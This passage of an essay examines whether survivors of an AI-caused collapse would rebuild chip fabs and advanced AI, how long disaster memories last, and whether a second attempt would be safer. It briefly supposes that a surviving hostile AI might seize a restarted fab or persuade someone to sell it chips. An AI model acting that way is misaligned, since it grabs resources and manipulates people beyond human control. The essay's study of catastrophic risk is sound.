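A small population might never return to making the most advanced chips. TSMC and ASML together employed more than 120,000 people at the end of 2024, not counting their suppliers. That would be about 1.5% of everyone alive if only eight million people survived, but 0.015% of a population of 800 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that a fairly small 2-nanometre production unit costs $25 billion to $35 billion. If eight million people each produced $10,000 worth of goods and services a year, building one would cost between 31% and 44% of their annual output, and the market for its chips would be tiny. They might reasonably make simpler chips until their population grew.

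The loss of the fabs would also harm any hostile AI that survived, unless it could run fabs of its own. If 10% of its remaining chips failed each year, 12% would be left after 20 years and 1.5% after 40. Survivors who feared such an AI would therefore have reason to wait before making advanced chips again. If they restarted a fab too early, the AI might seize it or persuade someone to sell it the chips.

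### A lasting world without advanced computing

If people rebuilt everything except advanced computing, and never regained it, their lives might be no worse than those of people in rich countries in the 1960s. They could have good food, hospitals, universities and democratic governments, and they would have lost far less than Ord's permanent foragers. On Bostrom's 2002 account this outcome would still be a crunch, and so an existential catastrophe, but that classification seems too simple.

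The world might also last a very long time, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If the population stayed at a billion for 500 million years, and each person lived for 80 years, there would be about six quadrillion more lives, roughly 50,000 times as many as there have been so far. Anyone who cares mainly about how well people live might think most of humanity's potential was intact. Someone who hopes for vastly more lives around other stars could think nearly all of it was lost, if settling other stars requires advanced computing. It probably does, although people reached the Moon in 1969 with very simple chips.

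Whether these people could become safe matters more. They would not face misaligned AI, and without powerful computers they might find it harder to design new diseases. But they could build nuclear weapons, and they would be worse at developing vaccines quickly or tracking asteroids. At a 0.1% annual risk of destroying themselves, they would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, and would almost certainly not last the hundreds of millions of years that make their future look so valuable.

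They could lower that risk by giving up nuclear weapons, and the loss of tacit knowledge would help them do so. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, the skill of designing bombs would fade once the last designers died, although they do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament also means dismantling the institutions and supply networks behind the weapons. A society that managed this could have a long and good future without advanced chips. If a society kept its weapons and never found another way to become safe, the permanent loss of computing could well be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody alive at the time felt deprived.

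## Whether a rebuilt society would build advanced AI again

If survivors rebuild, their descendants may be able to make advanced AI again. If they do, they will need to avoid causing another collapse.

### The case that AI would return

AI would be as useful to a rebuilt society as it is to this one. Rival states would want it for their economies and armies, and people would know from the ruins that it was possible. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further, arguing in *The future of AI is already written* that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose to do. The three have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

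Cases where people invented the same thing separately are evidence that a rebuilt society might build advanced AI again. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Whole civilisations have also arrived at the same inventions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, but both had irrigation, currency, street grids, the number zero and professional armies.

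In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched a database of more than 40 million journal articles for duplicate discoveries. They identified 12,564 influential papers that had displaced earlier work, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that had displaced the same predecessor as duplicate discoveries. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 each reworked results by Kurt Gödel, and both versions became foundations of computer science. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable once the right ideas are in place. Their method probably overstates the number of duplicates, because two papers can displace the same one without making the same discovery.

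In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) asks whether other civilisations would have invented the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity. He thinks they would not, and that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers. He thinks lists of inventions made independently by more than one person don't answer this question, because those inventors could draw on the same knowledge. Bell and Gray, for example, could both invent the telephone because both knew about electricity.

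Nobody can test that, but the objection is a good one, and it suggests that survivors' knowledge matters more than their intelligence. Engineers with physics textbooks and a ruined data centre to take apart would be in much the same position as Bell and Gray. The descendants of foragers who had lost every book would be closer to Mokyr's world without the West, where computers might never appear.

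Inventions can also take a long time to arrive after they become possible. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* gives the example of the hourglass. Craftsmen were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained GPT-4, a leading language model of its day, only two years after enough computing power became available, around 2020.

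In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago adds that the Aztecs made wheeled toys but never built carts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the sky, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Drago thinks AI came decades early because of particular decisions. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return.

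These examples are strong evidence against a fixed timetable but weaker evidence that a society could miss AI altogether. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, thinks accidents and policies can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. The first route to the computer ran through French silk looms, whose punched cards inspired Charles Babbage's designs and later the machines that counted the 1890 US census. A rebuilt society would not need to follow the same route, because it would already know that computers were worth building.

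### What might prevent it

A poorer world might take much longer. *Rise of the War Machines* uses almost 10,000 years of data from Seshat to examine what drove advances in military technology. The best predictors were world population, the connections between regions, and enabling inventions such as ironworking. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made little difference. These findings cover only pre-industrial weapons, but if they also hold for AI, a small and scattered population would delay its return, but an unfamiliar form of government might not.

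Energy could be another obstacle, since a society short of electricity might have better uses for it than training large models. Such a society could still build small models, so scarcity seems more likely to hold back superintelligence than to prevent AI altogether.

People might also ban AI because it had caused the collapse. Barnett and colleagues expect any ban to fail, because AI would quickly give whoever broke the ban an overwhelming advantage. Britain once outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but note that it has been possible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

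Encryption is a poor comparison, though, because anyone can copy software, whereas other countries would probably notice a factory making advanced chips. A ban on making these chips would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on AI programs, at least until people were making them for other purposes.

Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that arguments like Barnett and colleagues' leave out the possibility of a better coordinated civilisation. Humanity does not act as one agent now, but it might learn to, and could then choose which technologies to develop. This is possible, but nothing about a collapse makes it likely. The survivors would start out in separate groups and would have to build states before those states could agree on anything.

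MacAskill imagines a ban on advanced AI that works for centuries. People give up the technology after several near misses frighten them, and low birth rates shrink the world's population to a few hundred million by 2400, too few to keep making advanced chips. Even then, he expects the population to grow again and later generations to face AI once more. But to be useful, a ban would only have to last until people knew how to build AI safely.

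A rebuilt world seems likely to develop advanced AI again if it has rival states and large-scale chip production. If it has neither, advanced AI might be many centuries away.

### How long people would remember

A ban on advanced AI, or even ordinary caution about it, depends on people taking an old disaster seriously. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examines 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in what is now the Czech Republic. Seven extreme floods struck the region around the river Vltava in that time. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest water, but in the next 25 years they again built about as low as they had before the flood.

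Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations. However, the move uphill was larger outside the Vltava region than inside it, which makes it less certain that memories of these particular floods caused it. People may also have remembered the danger but accepted it, because they needed water every day, extreme floods came only once in several generations, and a growing population was running out of safer land. The descendants of an AI disaster's survivors might make a similar choice if they could see AI's benefits for themselves but knew of its dangers only from history books.

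MacAskill doubts that memory of a catastrophe would help much. He says neither the plagues of the sixth century nor even the influenza pandemic of 1918 left the world better prepared for Covid-19. A reader of his draft replied that the world probably responded better to Covid-19, including by developing vaccines very quickly, than it would have if there had never been a pandemic before.

Research on Covid-19 supports the reply over short periods. *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021) compared countries that had cases of SARS, a related disease, in 2003 with countries that had none. People in the SARS countries were already searching for information about the new virus in late January 2020, while people elsewhere paid little attention until March. Governments with SARS experience also imposed social distancing sooner. The gap was widest where SARS had killed people, and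 it held within continents, so it was not simply a difference between Asia and everywhere else.

Experience did not guarantee success. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* notes that the United States did badly despite having dealt with SARS and several other diseases. MacAskill seems to be right about memories a century old. The 1918 pandemic may have killed as many as 100 million people, but *Acquiring infection* reports that a search for "Spanish flu" in the online catalogue of London's Science Museum finds nothing. The museum has thousands of objects connected with the First World War.

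Some communities have been much better at remembering disasters. In 1907, a tsunami devastated the Indonesian island of Simeulue. *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* reports that grandmothers there told stories and sang about it for almost a century, and that the stories saved lives when another tsunami came in 2004. On the nearby coast of Sumatra, a tsunami had destroyed settlements in the late fourteenth century (Daly, Sieh and colleagues, 2019, *Archaeological evidence that a late 14th-century tsunami devastated the coast*). People had long since moved back, and the 2004 tsunami devastated the same areas.

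Stories might last far longer than that. Nunn and Reid (2015), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, matched Aboriginal stories of flooded coastlines to known changes in sea level and dated the stories to between about 7,250 and 13,070 years ago. Science News' *Handed-down tales tell of ancient sea level rise* calls the finding controversial. Even if the dates are right, they don't show that the stories changed what anyone did.

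Simeulue's lesson was easy to follow. When the ground shook hard and the sea drew back, people had to run uphill, and they lost an afternoon if no tsunami came. A lesson about AI might be just as simple to pass on, but a country that obeyed it could lose wealth and military strength every year. Survivors would also have to draw the right lesson. If an AI helped to design a disease, for instance, they might blame a foreign government and never learn that AI was involved.

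How much the memory of the collapse could help depends on how fast society recovers. If the collapse destroyed only the chip industry, people might make advanced chips again within several decades, while some witnesses were still alive. If it destroyed all industry, the rebuilders would live centuries later and have only records and stories.

### Whether a second attempt would be safer

A society that remembered the collapse could prepare in ways that ours did not. It would know that advanced AI was possible and could bring down a civilisation, so its governments might write rules before any company had a product to defend. It could also spend decades developing ways to check and control AI before allowing anyone to train a large model. Drago points out that people can build better defences without first building more powerful weapons. However, some of that research would be hard to do without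 a capable model to study.

Other differences would make a second attempt more dangerous. MacAskill mentions worse government, exhausted resources, and leftover weapons held by people who had lost the habit of treating them with caution. Knowledge of the past could also leave less time for safety research. Investors took decades to put serious money into neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, but investors in a rebuilt society could read that neural networks had worked and start much sooner.

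The kind of knowledge that survives matters, as well as the amount. One of MacAskill's readers suggests comparing how much knowledge would be lost about building AI and about aligning it. The worst case would be a society that remembered how to build AI but not how to align it. This is quite plausible, because the basic recipe for a language model is short: a large neural network, a lot of text and many chips. Lessons about safety, by contrast, include long lists of things that went wrong and methods that only seemed to work. The same reader later wondered whether keeping the recipe might help, since people could then build small models early and use them for safety experiments while chips were still scarce.

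Salib argues that people would rediscover alignment along with AI itself. This makes the worst case less likely, but it is reassuring only if today's alignment methods are good enough. If AI caused the collapse because those methods were inadequate, the rebuilders would rediscover methods that had already failed. They would need better ones, and there is no reason to expect those to come automatically with more powerful AI.

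### Chance and ignorance

Another of MacAskill's readers raised a more basic question about what it means to put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%. The outcome could depend on luck, as with a fair coin, or it could be already settled but unknown, as with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. One toss is enough to predict every later toss of the trick coin, but it doesn't help predict the next toss of a fair one.

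Alignment may be more like the trick coin. Perhaps enough training data makes any AI safe, or perhaps it never does. If it does, people who have built safe AI once could do it again after a collapse with no risk from misalignment. A second reader pointed out that most real risks mix the two kinds, because we are unsure how large a role luck plays. MacAskill agreed and added that engineered pandemics seem to depend more on chance, so they would make up a larger share of the danger in a rerun than his model suggests.

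These readers were discussing a first attempt that succeeds. The following illustration, which is not theirs and uses invented numbers, applies the same reasoning to one that fails. Suppose there are even odds between two possibilities: either AI brings disaster in 5% of attempts, or it does so in 80%. Before the first attempt, the expected risk is halfway between them, at 42.5%. Then the attempt ends in disaster. That is much more likely if the true risk is 80%, so

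chance that the true risk is 80% = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

The expected risk of the next attempt is then 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 5%, or about 76%. The disaster is evidence that AI was probably dangerous all along, but it did not make AI more dangerous. If people had known from the start that the risk was exactly 42.5%, the risk of the next attempt would still be 42.5% after the disaster.

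| Belief before the first attempt | Risk of the first attempt | Risk of the next after a success | Risk of the next after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is exactly 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Even odds that it is 5% or 80% | 42.5% | 18% | 76% |
| 42.5% chance that disaster is certain, otherwise no risk | 42.5% | 0% | 100% |

None of these figures accounts for what the rebuilders might learn from the collapse. In the middle row, those lessons would have to cut the risk by about 44% just to bring it back to the level people faced the first time.

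The calculation also assumes that the danger comes from AI itself and not from the people who build it. Suppose instead that a careful society faces a 5% risk and a reckless one 80%, and that half of all societies are reckless. A society that collapsed would then probably have been reckless. If the rebuilt society were no more likely than any other to be reckless, its risk would again be 42.5%. If it inherited the old society's habits, its risk would be about 76%.

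MacAskill uses similar reasoning but expects a later society to handle AI worse than today's. He thinks today's society is on track to handle it unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. In one of his examples, the risk rises from 5% the first time to 20% the second. If AI had caused the collapse, the same reasoning would instead favour the later society, because a society that had destroyed itself with AI would probably have been worse than average at handling it.

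### Whether a rebuilt society would be less free

MacAskill suspects that a rebuilt society would be less liberal and democratic than today's, and a reader of his draft suggested another reason to think so. A world government with tight control might prevent many global catastrophes, so the civilisations that collapse are more likely to be free and divided, and their replacements would be less free on average. Barnett and colleagues' comparison of the Aztecs and the Spanish also fits MacAskill's view. After 10,000 years apart, both societies had a monarch and a hereditary nobility, and neither was a democracy.

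Markets and elections are useful inventions, and survivors could read about them. In an online discussion of recovery from collapse, one participant argued that rebuilt societies would tend to adopt them because centuries of thought have not produced clearly better alternatives. Another was less sure, because the Soviet Union lasted for decades and China has grown rich without becoming democratic. The first participant also worried that central control works best when a government already knows which technologies it wants, while markets are better at finding new ones. Rebuilders would have a list of inventions to copy, which might give a dictatorship an advantage it lacked the first time. This is speculative, and a rebuilt world could easily contain both democracies and dictatorships, as today's does.

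Less freedom could make misaligned AI less likely. A single world government would have no rivals to race against and could shut down any laboratory that took risks. But with obedient AI in place of soldiers and officials, it might also stay in power permanently, which would be Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. If the old civilisation had been heading for permanent dictatorship, a collapse could give its survivors another chance to avoid it.

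Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society like today's has a 40% chance of a disaster from misaligned AI and, if it avoids that, a 20% chance of permanent dictatorship. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. If an authoritarian successor halved the risk of disaster to 20% but then had a 50% chance of permanent dictatorship, its chance of avoiding both would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Its people would have a worse chance of a good future even though its AI would be more likely to follow instructions.
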